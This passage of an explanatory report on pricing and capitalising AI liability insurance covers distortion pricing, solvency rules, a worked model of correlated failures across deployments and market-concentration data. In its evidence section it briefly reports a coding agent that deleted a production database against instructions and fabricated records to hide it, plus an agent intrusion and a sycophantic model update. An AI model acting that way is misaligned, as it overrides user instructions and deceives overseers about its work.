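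Insurers could also compensate policyholders by sharing surplus with them in good years. *Fairness principles for insurance contracts in the presence of default risk* (2020) considers contracts that pay policyholders a fixed share of that surplus once the insurer's owners have recovered their capital.

Major and Mildenhall also work through a more realistic example with two independent lines, each with an expected loss of 1. The thin-tailed line, where very large losses are rare, resembles commercial motor insurance and has a standard deviation of 0.25. The thick-tailed line resembles property insurance in catastrophe-prone areas and has a standard deviation of 1.25. The insurer has assets of 12.5, enough to cover losses in all but one year in 563. It prices using a Wang transform with λ = 0.755, which gives investors a return of 10 percent. The premiums are 1.057 for the thin-tailed line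 and 1.889 for the thick-tailed one.

Major and Mildenhall report a margin of 0.698 for the thick-tailed line, out of a total of 0.728. Their premiums and loss ratios imply larger margins, about 0.90 out of 0.96. Either way, the thick-tailed line bears roughly 95 percent of the margin, although both lines have the same expected loss.

The thin-tailed line's overall margin is positive here because the insurer has so much capital. The line's margin is negative in the layers below total losses of about 1.38. Losses are so likely to reach the lowest layers that the pool as a whole earns almost no margin there, so one line's negative margin offsets the other's positive margin. Major and Mildenhall expect negative overall margins mainly at insurers with less capital. A motor insurer that began selling AI cover without raising much new capital would be one example.

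### The cost of holding capital

The premium so far would be enough if investors covered the risk directly. An insurance company also has to recover the cost of keeping capital on its books, known as the frictional cost. Part of this cost is tax. Myers and Read explain that the United States taxes an insurer's investment income twice, first in the company and again when it reaches shareholders. They compare this to owning securities through a mutual fund that has to pay its own tax.

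Major and Mildenhall model frictional cost as a tax on capital at a rate δ. To charge each line for it, they need to know how much capital each line uses. Because every line earns the layer's return, ι(x) = (g(S(x)) − S(x))/(1 − g(S(x))), its capital and its full premium in the layer are

Qᵢ(x) = Mᵢ(x)/ι(x)

full premium = βᵢ(x)g(S(x)) + δQᵢ(x)

In the motor and AI example, premiums fund the entire bottom layer. The $360 million of capital sits in the upper layer and earns 10 percent, with $36 million allocated to motor and $324 million to AI. If δ were 2 percent, motor would pay another $0.72 million and AI another $6.48 million. Oddly, under the formula, a line with a negative margin in a layer must also have negative capital there, because otherwise its return could not match that of the other lines.

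Frictional costs matter most in the remote layers that a large shared failure would reach. Under the square root rule, a layer with a 0.01 percent chance of loss is priced at 1 cent per dollar of coverage before frictional costs. Investors still have to leave the other 99 cents with the insurer all year, and a 2 percent frictional cost on that money adds nearly 2 cents. About two thirds of the premium would then pay for frictional costs such as taxes. The 2 percent is only illustrative, since Major and Mildenhall leave the size of frictional costs, relative to margins, for future research.

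An insurer that used the industry's flat return on capital would charge far more for the same layer, about 9 cents per dollar at a flat 10 percent, before any frictional cost. Two insurers that agree on the odds of extreme AI losses could therefore quote prices that differ severalfold. In *Pricing and allocation*, Major and Mildenhall call the flat return unrealistic and blame it for many of the problems actuaries have with allocation.

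Frictional costs also determine whether a pool should be an insurance company. Major and Mildenhall reason that it should if pooling lowers the price of the risk by more than the cost of holding the capital. For the thousand independent policies in the last section, the saving is large enough to cover substantial frictional costs. For policies that all fail together, there is no saving, so an insurance company would only add to the price. Investors could sell such cover directly by buying, for example, catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens.

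Zanjani's *Pricing and capital allocation in catastrophe insurance* (2002) reaches a related conclusion without distortion pricing. If customers care about solvency and capital is costly, insurers charge high prices for any risk that threatens the company, even one unrelated to the rest of the economy. The price is high because the insurer needs a large amount of capital to stay as safe as it was before taking on the risk.

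### Other ways to divide the capital

Myers and Read value claims by option pricing, which is linear, but pooling can still save money in their model because it reduces the amount of costly capital.

In their example, an insurer holds $150 of capital and has three lines, each with expected future claims worth $100 today. The default value is $0.93, or 0.31 percent of the $300 in total claims. They keep that percentage constant and ask how much capital the insurer must add when one line grows slightly.

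| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital allocated at the margin | $38 | $50 | $63 | $150 |
| Capital needed as a separate company | $43 | $56 | $72 | $171 |
| Capital saved by closing the line | $35 | $46 | $58 | $139 |

If the first line's expected claims rise from $100 to $101, for example, the insurer needs another 38 cents of capital. Myers and Read prove that marginal amounts of this kind add up to the insurer's total capital, whatever the joint distribution of losses. (The first row appears to add up to $151 because of rounding.) Neither of the other two methods has this property.

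Pooling reduces the capital from $171 to $150. At a frictional cost of 2 percent, that $21 reduction saves 42 cents on claims worth $300. Under distortion pricing, pooling independent risks also lowers the price of the risk itself, and that saving was much larger in the earlier examples.

The marginal figures apply only to small changes, as Myers and Read stress. An insurer that already had the second and third lines would need $35 to add the first, not $38. A company deciding whether to start selling AI liability insurance would be adding a whole line, so it should compare the total capital it needs with and without the new business.

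Myers and Read assume that the risk of default lowers every line's premium by the same proportion. In *Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2010) instead give actual claims equal priority and find that the proportion generally differs between lines. In the motor and AI example, default costs the motor line 0.5 percent of its expected claims and the AI line half of its expected claims, because the AI line has claims only in years when the insurer fails.

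They therefore allocate capital by each line's share of a digital default option, a contract that pays a fixed amount if the insurer defaults. They reason that policyholders benefit from the last dollar of capital only in a default, when equal priority divides it in proportion to claims. A line's share is βᵢ(a), calculated with linear pricing probabilities. In the motor and AI example, motor gets 10 percent of the capital and the AI line 90 percent, the same as under the natural allocation. The two methods give different results when capital is spread over many layers, because the natural allocation also depends on each line's results in years when the insurer is solvent. Major and Mildenhall find that solvent years affect the margins more than default years do.

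Gründl and Schmeiser (2007), in an article also called *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, object that Myers and Read don't need to allocate capital to set prices. If an insurer knows the pricing probabilities, it can value each line's payments directly. The insurer's capital affects those payments, but it doesn't have to be divided among the lines. Gründl and Schmeiser add that Myers and Read's method may even produce the wrong prices when there are frictional costs.

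The first objection largely doesn't apply to Major and Mildenhall's approach, because they derive each line's premium before allocating any capital and use the allocation only to share out the frictional cost. That cost may be a small part of the premium for most lines, but it could be the largest part for cover against a shared AI failure, so the choice of allocation method would materially affect the price of that cover.

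The allocation also may not describe anything real. D'Arcy (2012), in *Capital Allocation in the Property-Liability Insurance Industry*, calls it a theoretical exercise because one line's loss could use up all of the firm's capital, though he accepts that firms need some allocation to set prices and judge performance. The answer is also not always unique. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) allows a wider class of risk measures, under which several divisions of the premium are usually acceptable and the insurer has to pick one. Major and Mildenhall get a unique result by choosing a distortion and assuming equal priority. Their approach may spread despite these doubts, since the Casualty Actuarial Society has put it on the syllabus of its advanced pricing exam, according to IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing*.

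### The 1-in-200 rule

So far we have taken the amount of the insurer's assets as given. In practice it depends on solvency rules such as the 1-in-200 standard, which is a value-at-risk rule. The value-at-risk of a loss at 0.5 percent is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding.

The rule depends on how often the insurer runs out of money, not on how much it then owes. If the chance of a shared failure in the motor and AI example is 0.4 percent, or once in 250 years, the insurer can pay in full in all other years with assets of $100 million, so the rule requires no more than that. After a failure it would owe $1 billion and every claimant would get 10 cents on the dollar, so the motor policyholders would collect $10 million of the $100 million they were owed. If the chance of failure were 0.6 percent, the insurer would need $1 billion. An underwriter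 can't tell from a few years of AI claims whether the chance is 0.4 or 0.6 percent, but the required assets differ by a factor of ten.

Less lopsided portfolios have smaller jumps. A regulator can also reduce the problem by using tail value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes. If the chance of failure is 0.4 percent, four fifths of those outcomes cost $1 billion and the rest cost $100 million, so the insurer would need $820 million. The capital requirement still depends on the estimated probability, but it changes gradually as the estimate changes.

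Huggenberger and Albrecht (2022), in *Risk Pooling and Solvency Regulation*, report that Europe's current solvency rules (Solvency II) use value-at-risk, while American capital charges for underwriting risk are proportional to premiums. Under a simple proportional rule, each policy requires the same capital whether it fails independently or together with all the others.

The rules also have a gap on the asset side. Regele and Gründl (2021), in *Asset Concentration Risk and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, point out that European and American rules cover an insurer's exposure to any one company but not to a whole sector. The concentrations they found at American insurers between 2009 and 2018 were in finance, government and real estate. But an insurer that held many shares or bonds of AI companies could lose money on them in the same year that its AI policyholders made claims.

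### Do policyholders gain from a larger pool?

A larger pool of independent policies needs less capital per policy, but its customers may not benefit. Huggenberger and Albrecht study an insurer whose owners and customers are different people. They keep the premium fixed, share any shortfall equally, and assume only that the policies are interchangeable, which allows their losses to be dependent. A larger pool never leaves a risk-averse policyholder worse off if capital is proportional to premiums, but it can if a value-at-risk rule sets the capital.

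In their most relevant example, every policyholder pays a premium of 2, and each year there is a 4 percent chance of a crash that hits all of them. The average loss is 10 in a crash and 1.67 in an ordinary year, when losses are independent with a standard deviation of 4. The insurer is allowed to default in up to 5 percent of years. The correlation between any two losses is only 0.15, but policyholders become steadily worse off as the pool grows.

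The crash is just rare enough that the rule doesn't require capital for it. With a single policy, ordinary losses vary so much that the insurer must have about 9.6 available, including the premium, which is also enough to cover most of the loss in a crash. In a pool of 30, ordinary losses largely average out, and the requirement drops to about 3.4 per policy. The average loss per policy in a crash is still 10, so each policyholder would go short by about 6.6. Pooling makes ordinary years less risky, so the owners withdraw capital that would have helped pay claims in a crash.

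An AI insurer under the 1-in-200 rule would face the same problem if it expected a shared failure less than once in 200 years. As it signed up more deployers, their separate mistakes would average out and its capital per policy would fall, while the cost per policy of a shared failure would stay the same. The low correlation could also mislead an underwriter, who might well see 0.15 in ordinary claims data and conclude that the risks were diversifiable.

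Huggenberger and Albrecht's test for whether value-at-risk rules are safe for customers uses the amount by which the tail value-at-risk of the average claim per policy exceeds its value-at-risk. Every risk-averse policyholder prefers a larger pool, at every permitted default probability, if and only if this difference never increases as the pool grows. Independent, normally distributed losses pass the test, but independence alone is not enough. In one of their examples, losses are independent and adding policies sometimes makes customers worse off.

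Competition could weaken this result, because an insurer might have to offer lower premiums or more capital to keep its customers. The problem disappears in a mutual insurer that shares all profits and losses equally among its members. The members would get back any capital not needed for claims, so they would gain nothing by withdrawing it, though they would still bear the losses from the crash themselves.

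An insurer could also keep the dangerous line in a separate company. *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, by Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, models a competitive market in which capital is costly, liability is limited and insurers use standard contracts. In this model, insurers with many lines dominate when risks are numerous, similar and independent. Single-line insurers often do better if the risks are few, correlated or very unequal, partly because a combined insurer has to choose one level of capital for customers who want different amounts of safety. Customers of the safer lines may also leave to avoid subsidising the others.

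American regulators already require this separation for mortgage and municipal bond insurance. Several large bond and mortgage insurers failed in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and the losses did not spread to policyholders in other lines. But separation gives up whatever diversification the lines could still provide. An insurance group is a compromise, because its members are separate companies that can transfer capital and risk to one another. Schlütter and Gründl (2011), in *Who benefits from building insurance groups?*, find that such a group can offer safer cover at lower premiums than stand-alone insurers would choose. But the transfers have to be optional, or the motor insurer would again be paying for the AI failure.

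Guarantee funds protect some customers whichever structure an insurer chooses. Myers and Read explain that in American retail insurance, a state fund typically pays the claims on an insolvent company's policies, up to a limit, then collects the money from solvent companies. This works if insurers fail one at a time. Two hundred insurers that each met the 1-in-200 standard would average one default a year, and if their risks were independent, the survivors could easily pay. If all two hundred had insured businesses that relied on the same model, most could default in the same year, leaving few solvent companies to contribute.

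## A worked calculation: many deployments, one shared failure

This section uses a small model to work through a numerical example of the pricing and capital rules from the last two sections. The inputs are invented, so the results show how the rules work and are not estimates for any real AI system.

An insurer sells one-year policies to many companies whose AI systems run on the same model. Each policy pays 1 unit if the company's system fails. With a unit of $1 million, a premium of 0.04 is $40,000. With probability q = 0.001, a defect in the shared model makes every system fail in the same year. Otherwise, each system fails independently with probability p = 0.01. The insurer prices with the square-root distortion, g(s) = √s, and at first holds enough assets to pay every claim.

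### The price floor

The expected loss on each policy is q + (1 − q)p = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011. A single policy costs the square root of that, about 0.105.

In a very large pool, the luck of individual companies averages out. The average claim per policy is 0.01 in an ordinary year and 1 in a shared failure, which leaves two layers to price. Losses always reach the layer from 0 to p, so it costs p. They reach the layer from p to 1 with probability q, so it costs g(q) per unit:

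price per policy = p + (1 − p)g(q) = 0.01 + 0.99 × √0.001 ≈ 0.041

| Policies in the pool | Price of each with no shared failure | Price of each with the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.041 |

Pooling removes the margin on the independent failures, which is about two thirds of the margin on a single policy. The rest remains no matter how many policies the insurer sells, and a pool of a thousand policies is within 5 percent of that minimum. The upper layer, which only a shared failure reaches, accounts for 9 percent of the expected loss and 76 percent of the price.

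Other measures of risk have a similar floor. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same model for AI agents and calculates the variance that remains in an unlimited pool. With the inputs here, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below 0.031, about ten times its value for a thousand independent policies. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for tail value-at-risk when many agents share a foundation model. Its formula puts the average loss in the worst 0.5 percent of years at 0.208 per policy, or 19 times the expected loss. The paper compares it to a standard result for bank loans, in which a recession takes the place of the shared model.

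Better information about each customer would not lower the floor. Xu and colleagues price each agent's risk from records of what it did and whose assets it could touch. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Such records help an insurer estimate p for each deployment, but they contain little information about q if the shared failure has never happened. Xu and colleagues therefore want a separate layer of cover for common failures. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* likewise prices independent incidents separately from those that hit many firms at once.

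Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest correlated loss would exceed what any buyer would plausibly pay. In this calculation, the floor on that premium is $41,000 for $1 million of cover, almost four times the expected loss. But a company that judged its own risk by the same square root would pay up to $105,000, so it and the insurer could still agree on a price.

The amount of capital is a more serious obstacle. A thousand policies bring in $43 million in premiums and need another $957 million from investors, who earn 3.4 percent on it. If holding that capital added a frictional cost of 2 percent a year, the price per policy would rise from 0.043 to 0.062. Fifty thousand policies could produce $50 billion in claims, and Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover beyond roughly that amount. The formula would still give a price of about 0.042 at that size, because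 a distortion price does not depend on whether investors have the money.

### The same risk under other pricing rules

Under the Wang transform with λ = 0.755, which Major and Mildenhall used for their thin-tailed and thick-tailed lines, g(q) is 0.0098 instead of 0.0316, and the price falls to 0.020. If investors require a flat 10 percent on all capital, the premium P must satisfy P = 0.011 + 0.10 × (1 − P), which gives 0.10. A single policy costs the same under the flat rule, so pooling saves nothing, because the shared failure forces the insurer to hold the full limit behind every policy however large the pool is.

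Fitting a distortion to the insurer's existing business would not determine which one to use. The documentation for aggregate fits the proportional hazard and Wang distortions, and three others, to the motor book described earlier. All five give the same premium for that book but very different prices for the AI pool.

| Distortion fitted to the motor book | Price per AI policy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
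| Average of the worst 61 percent of outcomes | 0.0116 | 0.0006 |
| Dual power, 1 − (1 − s)^1.944 | 0.0119 | 0.0009 |
| Wang transform, λ = 0.44 | 0.0140 | 0.0030 |
| Proportional hazard, s^0.687 | 0.0186 | 0.0076 |
| Flat 10 percent on all capital | 0.1009 | 0.0899 |

The largest margin is about 140 times the smallest. We cannot tell from the motor book which margin is right, because its assets cover losses only up to the one-in-100-year level, and the shared failure is a one-in-1,000-year event. Major and Mildenhall's example has enough assets for all but one year in 563, which still does not cover a one-in-1,000-year loss. Pricing a rare shared failure therefore requires extrapolation under any of these rules, and evidence for the price would have to come from markets that already trade very remote risks, such as catastrophe bonds.

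### Several providers

Suppose now that the companies divide equally among three model providers. Each provider's model has its own 0.001 chance of a shared failure, independent of the others, so the expected loss on each policy is unchanged. The chance that at least one model fails is now about 0.003, but one failure hits only a third of the policies. The first third of the upper layer costs √0.002997 = 0.0547 per unit. Losses reach the second third only if two models fail in the same year, so it costs just 0.0017, and the last third costs almost nothing. The price is

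0.01 + 0.33 × (0.0547 + 0.0017 + 0.00003) ≈ 0.029

| Arrangement | Price per policy |
|---|---|
| One provider | 0.041 |
| Three equal providers | 0.029 |
| Five equal providers | 0.025 |
| Ten equal providers | 0.021 |
| Three providers with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the policies | 0.034 |
| Three equal providers, with a tenth of each one's failure risk common to all | 0.034 |
| Three equal providers, with half of each one's failure risk common to all | 0.040 |

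The margin now falls as the number of providers grows, much as it fell with the number of policies in an independent pool, and similarly slowly. It takes about four equal providers to halve it. Even a small common cause undoes much of this gain, because it brings back losses in which every provider fails at once. If the three models share half of their failure risk, perhaps through the same training data or a common software component, most of the saving disappears.

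Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, study the same problem for cloud computing by simulating a portfolio of 5,000 small and medium-sized firms that use five cloud providers. They allow losses from different providers to be correlated. For the two most reliable providers, they assume a 16 percent chance that a firm loses money from outages at both in a given year, twice what it would be if the outages were independent. They chose such figures as plausible values because there are too few data to estimate them.

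They recommend that an insurer balance its customers across providers, choosing the mix that minimises the sum of two terms. One is the variance of losses in ordinary years. The other is a weighted sum of the insurer's exposures to each provider, with weights that reflect how much a complete failure would cost. Because the weighted sum is linear, if all five providers are equally dangerous, it is the same whether the insurer spreads its customers evenly or puts them all with one provider. Only the variance term then favours spreading them. An insurer that wants to limit its loss from a single failure would do better with a nonlinear measure, such as a distortion price or a cap on its exposure to each provider.

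Lopez and Nkameni control the balance of the whole portfolio because they don't want insurers to turn away individual firms for using the wrong provider. A company can also reduce its own exposure by keeping a second supplier. Leung and colleagues consider this practical already, provided the second supplier has real capacity to take over. The company's policy would then pay only if both models failed, or if the first one caused damage before the company switched.

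Agents built on separate models may still fail together if they respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee add to each agent's harm a fraction of the average harm done by the others. If that fraction is a half, the floor doubles. A constant fraction only amplifies a shared failure that already exists. But if agents rely on each other more under stress, a floor appears even when they have no model in common, because the stress becomes the shared cause. In that case, adding providers helps only if the agents also work in separate groups that don't all come under stress at once.

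### A low price for missing cover

If there is again one provider, but the insurer holds assets of only 0.02 per policy, including premiums, it can pay twenty claims on a thousand policies. Counting shared failures, it will receive more than twenty claims about once in 400 years, so it meets the 1-in-200 standard. It can ignore the shared failure under this standard because q is below 0.005.

In a large pool, the bottom layer now costs 0.01 and the thin layer above it costs 0.01 × √0.001. The total is 0.0103, a quarter of the price of full cover.

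| Assets per policy | Price per policy | Share of each claim paid in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0103 | 2 percent |
| 0.10 | 0.0128 | 10 percent |
| 0.50 | 0.0255 | 50 percent |
| 1.00 | 0.0413 | 100 percent |

A company that owes $1 million after a shared failure would get $20,000 from the insurer with the lowest assets and would have to find the other $980,000. If it bought the missing cover from investors under the same distortion, it would pay 0.98 × √0.001 = 0.031. Adding that to 0.0103 brings the total back to 0.0413. Covering the whole risk therefore costs the same as before, and the insurer charges less because the customer keeps most of the risk.

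Customers would struggle to tell whether an insurer holds enough assets to cover the shared failure. Both policies promise $1 million, and in 999 years out of 1,000 a large pool with low assets pays its claims as reliably as one with full assets. The insurer with full assets would have to quote four times as much as its rival for a difference its customers may never see.

*The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz, 2013) shows how much risk the choice of capital rule can hide. In its model, each policy has six chances a year to lose 10. The probability of each loss is one in six normally and one in two in a crisis, which hits all policies at once. Investors earn 15 percent on capital. The table shows the resulting charge per policy in a pool of 10,000.

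| Chance of a crisis | Charge if value-at-risk sets the capital | Charge if tail value-at-risk sets it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.029 | 0.323 |
| 1 percent | 2.837 | 2.970 |

Both rules use a threshold of 1 percent. A once-in-1,000-years crisis makes the tail value-at-risk charge almost nine times as large but slightly lowers the value-at-risk charge. When the chance of a crisis reaches 1 percent, the value-at-risk charge jumps almost a hundredfold.

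### AI policies beside an ordinary line

Few insurers would sell AI liability alone. Suppose the insurer also has an ordinary line and, for every AI policy, holds total assets of 0.6 and is certain to lose 0.5 on that line. The AI pool is large, so it costs 0.01 per policy in an ordinary year and 1 per policy in a shared failure. After a shared failure, claims total 1.5 per AI policy, and with equal priority every claimant receives 40 percent of what they are owed.

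| Per AI policy | Ordinary line | AI line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in an ordinary year | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Claims in a shared failure | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Payment in a shared failure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected payment | 0.4997 | 0.0104 | 0.5101 |
| Premium under the natural allocation | 0.4905 | 0.0223 | 0.5128 |

Each premium is the average payment, recalculated with the probability of the shared failure raised from 0.001 to √0.001 = 0.0316. For the ordinary line, the premium is 0.9684 × 0.5 + 0.0316 × 0.2 = 0.4905.

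The ordinary policyholders pay 0.0095 less than their claims of 0.5. As in the earlier motor example, this credit is the market price of the loss they would bear in a shared failure, here 0.3 × 0.0316.

An insurer that overlooked the credit would charge the ordinary line 0.5, as if default were impossible. It could then collect the same total by charging only 0.0128 for each AI policy, a little over half the correct price. In the table of asset levels above, 0.0128 is the correct price for an AI policy backed by assets of 0.10, which pays 10 percent of each claim in a shared failure. This insurer's AI policyholders would instead get 40 percent, and the ordinary policyholders would fund the difference without compensation.

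The mistake would look profitable for a long time, because in an ordinary year the AI line would pay claims of about 0.01 per policy against a premium of 0.0128. The insurer would therefore have good reason to sell more. If it doubled the number of AI policies and added only their premiums to its assets, everyone's recovery in a shared failure would drop from 40 percent to about 25 percent. Ordinary policyholders would bear part of that drop even though they had changed nothing about their own insurance.

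Some ordinary policyholders might leave, because their losses are certain and another insurer could offer them full cover for 0.5 with no risk of default. Xu and colleagues simulate a related problem, in which an insurer charges every user of an AI agent the same premium. Customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and drop out, and the premium rises towards the cost of the riskiest customers who remain. Ordinary policyholders may be slower to leave, because they overpay through weaker cover instead of a higher premium. If they did leave, and the insurer's assets fell by the same 0.5, the AI policyholders would be left with assets of 0.10 and a recovery of 10 percent.

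Higher assets would solve the problem more directly. With assets of 1.5 per AI policy, the insurer could pay every claim. The ordinary line would then pay 0.5, and the AI line would pay the full 0.0413.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes q is known. If q were 0.0001, the price with full assets would be 0.020, and if it were 0.01, the price would be 0.109. An insurer can't distinguish these values of q from a short claims history. The probability of ten years without a shared failure is 99 percent if q is 0.001 and 90 percent if it is 0.01. It would take about 3,000 years without a shared failure to reject a q of 0.001 at the usual 5 percent level, and the technology would not stay the same for that long. Lopez and Nkameni consider the probability of a cloud catastrophe impossible to estimate accurately, so they calculate the loss if it happens without assigning it a probability.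 That is enough to set a limit on exposure, but an insurer still needs some value of q to set a premium.

Most real failures would also hit only some of the deployments. If a shared failure happened once in 100 years and hit a tenth of the policies, the expected loss would be the same as before, but the price would be 0.020 instead of 0.041. The fraction of policies hit could be hard to predict when a failure spreads from one system to another. Nagaraj and Lee model a compromise that spreads between connected agents, and its reach depends on how many others each compromised agent infects on average. If that average is below one, the outbreak stays negligible in a large network. At 1.1 it can reach 18 percent of the agents, and at 2 it can reach 80 percent. A modest change in how agents connect could therefore turn a minor incident into something close to the shared failure in the worked calculation.

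The model makes every claim the same size. If claim sizes varied independently, they would average out in a large pool and the price would not change. But in a shared failure, the same circumstances may make every claim large. Lopez and Nkameni include this effect by giving all of a cloud provider's customers the same length of outage in a catastrophe, although some customers have backup plans and recover sooner. For AI, the equivalent might be how long a defect goes unnoticed. Suppose the average claim in a shared failure is still 1, but every claim is 0.5 nine times out of ten and 5.5 otherwise. If the policy limits are high enough to cover this, the price rises to 0.076, although the expected loss is the same. A limit of 1 would prevent the increase by leaving the largest losses with the policyholders.

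Finally, the model assumes all claims are settled within a year, but liability claims can take many years to arrive. Some policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the claim is made. If a defect did damage for three years before anyone found it, the insurer could owe each company three annual limits under such policies, and might already have returned the capital from the earlier years to its investors. Other policies cover claims made during the policy year. The first wave of claims would then fall in one year, but the insurer could raise its prices or exclude the defect at renewal, and companies sued later might have no cover. Slow claims give an insurer time to earn investment income and raise new capital, though investors may be reluctant to provide it once they know how many claims are still to come.

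## Evidence from deployed AI systems: which failures are shared

The worked calculation assumed a one-in-1,000 chance each year that every policyholder's AI system would fail together. Nothing like that has happened yet, so the evidence comes from smaller incidents, cloud outages, and experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes.

Trout and colleagues describe several causes that could bring many claims at once. Some start with a single supplier, such as a model provider or a cloud company, and an insurer can limit its exposure to these by covering the customers of several suppliers. This diversification doesn't help with causes that affect everyone, such as a court ruling or a weakness common to all models.

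### Three model providers

Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80 percent of deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They cite *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which gives the three companies 88 percent of the business market, measured by spending rather than by number of deployments. Tully and colleagues asked roughly 500 American decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the scale of each business, and compared the results with published financial figures. A bank that spends $10 million on coding tools would therefore count a thousand times as much as a clinic that spends $10,000 on a patient chatbot, though the clinic may be more likely to face a claim from an outsider.

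Menlo Ventures has also invested heavily in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). Menlo Ventures' earlier survey of 150 people, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), gave the three companies a smaller combined share. Langfuse (2025), which sells monitoring software to AI developers, found a different order in its own data.

| Share of the market, in percent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
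|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 32 | 25 | 20 | 77 |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7 | 55 | 13 | 76 |

The combined share is at least three quarters in every row, so the market is concentrated. The individual shares differ too much from row to row for an insurer to estimate how far its own business depends on one provider, and they change quickly. Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share at 12 percent in 2023, and in Langfuse's data the smaller providers' share grew from 10 to 24 percent in a year. Insurers may not be able to find out by asking customers either, because companies buy 76 percent of their AI tools ready-made, according to Tully and colleagues, and a buyer may not know which model a product runs on.

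If the providers' failures were independent, the shares in the December 2025 row would give a price of about 0.030 in the worked calculation. That is almost the same as the price for three equal providers and well below the 0.041 for a single provider. An insurer can count on this saving only if the providers' models fail independently.

### A defect or an update at one provider

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, to make it more flattering and agreeable. Many users found the result sycophantic, and it could reinforce a user's delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later.

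If a thousand companies had offered health advice or companionship through apps built on the updated model, each could have faced claims from users whom its app had encouraged to do something harmful. The claims would all have dated from the same week. Trout and colleagues mention no such wave of claims. The seven families who sued over psychosis and suicide in November 2025 sued the chatbots' developers, so harm of this general kind has led to serious claims against a few companies rather than moderate claims against thousands.

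A defect that lasts only a week also causes fewer claims, about a fiftieth as many as one that lasts a year if harm builds up steadily. Trout and colleagues think people underrate this benefit of a fast-moving technology. Developers rebuild large parts of AI systems every few months, so a hidden defect can seldom do damage for decades, as a toxic chemical can. But every update can introduce a new defect, and retiring a model can change how thousands of businesses' systems behave at once.

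Two other features of the market limit the damage from one provider's mistake. Providers offer several families of models, such as small fast ones and slower ones that reason at length, and these tend to fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues add that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready, but give no data for this.

A backup helps only if somebody notices the failure. Trout and colleagues warn elsewhere that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong answers. A company would switch to its backup within minutes if its model stopped responding, but it might go months without noticing that the model was giving subtly bad advice. Backups therefore protect against outages much better than against defects, which are the more likely source of liability claims.

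The faulty component may also be an application that many companies use. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Agentforce, a Salesforce product, and could have leaked customers' records. They reported it before it caused any known large-scale damage, and Trout and colleagues say the same is true of most documented vulnerabilities.

Many known failures hit just one deployment. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, despite instructions to change nothing, and invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. An autonomous agent broke into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, within two hours by exploiting a flaw in the platform. The Replit case probably involved a tendency that the underlying model would show elsewhere, but that tendency caused a loss only under a particular set of instructions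 and permissions. Other customers of the same model would face such circumstances at different times, if at all. Failures like these belong in the independent part of the worked calculation, and an insurer can pool them.

### Cloud and model outages

Trout and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply about 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at AWS tried to update the same data at the same time, which caused an outage of up to 12 hours. CyberCube, which models cyber losses, estimated that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers $38 million to $581 million, according to Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society. That is about $540 to $8,300 per organisation. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CyberCube thought the lower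 end more likely and called such events "modeled, priced for, and underwritten".

Waiting periods are one reason the estimate is low. Cover for a supplier's outage often starts only after eight hours or more, so many affected businesses could claim nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* found that cyber policies otherwise place few restrictions on cover for events that hit many companies. Insurers' losses would therefore rise steeply in a longer outage. If a policy pays only for the hours after the first eight, a 24-hour outage costs the insurer four times as much as a 12-hour one.

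Larger outages are possible. The modelling firm Parametrix put American losses from the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 at more than $5 billion, of which insurers owed only a small part. Trout and colleagues cite higher estimates, in the tens of billions. In 2017, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that an extreme cloud failure could cost the world economy between $15 billion and $121 billion.

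These figures are an imperfect guide to AI liability because most of the cost of a cloud outage is customers' own lost income, which cyber insurance covers and liability insurance doesn't. Outages do show how many businesses one supplier's failure can affect, and how little each may lose if the supplier fixes it within a day.

Different model providers can also have outages at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had problems within a few hours. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints from users in the United States about ChatGPT alone. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, Anthropic's models slowed down at 15:23 local time and the company installed a repair at 18:16, while OpenAI's trouble lasted from 16:43 to 18:55. For about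 an hour and a half, a business that used one of these two companies and kept the other as its backup might have found neither reliable.

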